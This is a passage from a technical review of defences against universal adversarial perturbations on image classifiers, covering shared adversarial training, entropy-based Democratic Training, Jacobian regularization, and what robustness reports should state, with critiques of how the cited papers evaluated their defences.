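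The attacks on the finished networks are better evidence, because a new perturbation should do much more damage if v was far too weak during training. On CIFAR-10, a new perturbation lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. On AlexNet, it lowered accuracy by 7.5 points after the standard method and by 20 points after the low-cost one. The low-cost method computes the gradient for v before the weights change, so its v is always slightly out of date. This may partly explain the difference. Stronger attacks might lower all of these accuracies further.

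A direct test would be to pause training at intervals, compute a perturbation from scratch for the current weights, and compare its fooling rate with v's. Neither paper reports this comparison.

Mummadi and colleagues avoid the problem by computing new perturbations for every mini-batch. Shared adversarial training, their method, splits the mini-batch into groups of s images and computes one pattern for each group in four or five gradient steps. Each pattern overfits its group, so the damage it does there tends to overstate what one universal pattern can do. This helps a defender, because a network that resists the group patterns should also resist universal ones, provided the short search finds patterns nearly as damaging as the worst ones for each group.

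With groups of 64, the budget needed to cause a 75 percent error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 14.9 to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy. It rose to 44.1 when clean accuracy was allowed to fall from 93.3 to 90 percent. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the budget rose from 8.4 to 15.0 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 25.6 with a loss of about five points. Training took as long as ordinary adversarial training. The two papers use different networks and measures, so their results don't show whether recomputing the patterns works better than updating a single one.

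An average over the dataset can also hide weak classes. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a universal perturbation doesn't attack all classes equally, so the network trained against it is more robust on some classes than others. They trained with a separate perturbation for each class and reported better accuracy on both clean and perturbed images. This is a reason for testers to report fooling rates by class as well as overall.

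### Democratic Training

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) describes a way to repair a trained network without computing any universal perturbations. The method is based on the observation that a targeted universal perturbation makes a few features dominate the network's later layers.

They measure this dominance by converting a layer's outputs into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1 and computing the entropy

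$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

With four outputs, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give 0.17. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropies in early layers, but in deep layers the entropy of perturbed images was clearly lower and close to that of the perturbation shown alone. This fits the view that the perturbation acts as a strong feature and overrides the image.

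The repair works as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean, labelled images.
2. Change each image in small steps, within the budget, to lower the entropy of one late layer.
3. Train the network to give the correct label for both the clean and the low-entropy images.

The repair needs a set of clean images at most 5 percent the size of the training set, which for ImageNet could still be about 60,000 images. The defender doesn't have to know the attacker's target class. The repair took 7 to 36 minutes per network.

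Sun and colleagues tested their defence on seven networks, with eight targeted perturbations each. On average, it cut the share of images that received the attacker's label from 79.4 to 2.8 percent and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. They also tried a defence much like the 2017 fine-tuning, with a pool of ten perturbations aimed at the known target, which left that share at 22.3 percent.

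However, the attacker had computed those perturbations for the original networks. The 2017 test was stricter because it attacked the fine-tuned network with a perturbation computed for that network. Sun and colleagues run this stricter test on six of their networks in an appendix, and the defense does considerably worse.

| Network and dataset | Original network | Repaired, old perturbations | Repaired, new perturbations |
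|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Average | 77.0% | 2.6% | 23.6% |

Recomputing the perturbation raises the average success rate ninefold. Sun and colleagues still call the new rate "very low", which is hard to accept for the networks near 40 percent. The success rate counts only images that received the target label. The new perturbations reduced the repaired networks' average accuracy to 48.6 percent, from about 79 percent on clean images, so many other images received a wrong label other than the target. The attack used the same settings as before, and a longer or better-tuned attack might do more damage.

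In another test, the attacker knows about the defence and adds a loss term to keep the entropy from falling. The attack's success rate on the repaired ResNet50 stayed at or below 0.1 percent. But the attacker apparently computed these perturbations for the original network, because the success rate was also 0.1 percent without the extra term, far below the 11.5 percent in the table. The paper doesn't report an attack that both avoids low entropy and uses the repaired network's gradients.

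The defence is weaker against untargeted perturbations, where entropy separates clean and perturbed images less clearly. It reduced the average fooling rate from 90.7 to 30.0 percent, but the rate for VGG19 was still 55.9 percent. Here too the perturbations seem to have been made for the original networks, so 30 percent may understate the fooling rate of perturbations made for the defended ones.

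### Penalising the Jacobian

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested a defence against their own attack. The attack maximises the change J(x)v in a hidden layer, so they proposed adding the size of the Jacobian, summed over the current mini-batch and a few layers near the input, to the training loss. They left the experiments to future work.

Storing the Jacobian is impractical, but a defender can estimate one common measure of its size, the sum of its squared entries, without doing so. If u is a list of random signs, then

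$$E\,\|J(x)^{\top}u\|_2^2=\|J(x)\|_F^2 ,$$

where the right-hand side is that sum. Each estimate needs only one backward pass. Since ‖J(x)v‖₂ is at most ‖J(x)‖_F times ‖v‖₂, a small value limits the effect of every perturbation to first order. This is more than a defence against universal attacks requires, since it also suppresses directions that matter for only one image. It also limits the change only where the first-order approximation holds.

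*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that this regularization made networks up to four times as robust to universal perturbations. The tests used a small LeNet network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of 28 by 28 pixel images, so they are weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers. In *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*, Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues used groups of networks because defences against universal perturbations often reduce accuracy.

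*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) measured robustness to tailored attacks. A stronger penalty reduced one measure of the Jacobian from 1,280 to 3.1 and narrowed the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. A network that resists tailored perturbations of a given size also resists universal ones of that size, but universal attacks usually allow larger perturbations.

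### What a report should state

Many of the published fooling rates are hard to compare because the papers leave out part of the procedure. A useful report of a batch-trained perturbation gives the budget, the loss and the following details:

- **Distinct images.** The report should say how many images influenced the perturbation and how the researchers chose them. For their CIFAR-10 tests, Mummadi and colleagues had 5,000 images available, but 200 updates with mini-batches of 16 can use at most 3,200 of them.
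- **Mini-batch size.** It should be clear whether the attack redraws its images for each update or keeps a fixed batch.
- **Updates and step size.** A number of passes isn't enough, since the updates then depend on the number of images. In their ImageNet tests, Mummadi and colleagues make only 20 updates, which sounds like too few, but the steps add up to four times the budget, so every pixel value can reach its limit.
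- **Random draws.** A single draw, like the 64 images of Khrulkov and Oseledets, makes layers easier to compare but doesn't show how well another draw would have worked.
- **Separate test images.** The test set should exclude the images used for training and those used to choose settings, and its size should be given. With the 512 test images in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mummadi and colleagues, the margin of error is about four points.
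- **Spread across repeats.** Each repeat should start again with new images, or at least a new order, and the report should list all the results.

*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) follows two good practices. It reports success rates for both the training images and a separate test set, which shows how much the perturbation has overfitted. It also tests random patterns of the same size, which shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have caused.

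A test of a defended network should report accuracy on clean and perturbed images as well as the fooling rate, because a classifier that gives every image the same label has a fooling rate of zero. The attacker in the test should know how the defence works and compute the perturbation for the defended network itself.

Suppose perturbations from five training runs fool a network on 76, 79, 80, 82 and 83 percent of 50,000 test images. Someone comparing two attacks needs the mean of 80 and the standard deviation of 2.7, because another attack that scores 82 in a single run may be no better. Someone testing the classifier should use the strongest perturbation. Even after allowing for its selection as the best of five, its true fooling rate is very probably at least 82 percent, and the best possible perturbation is at least as strong.
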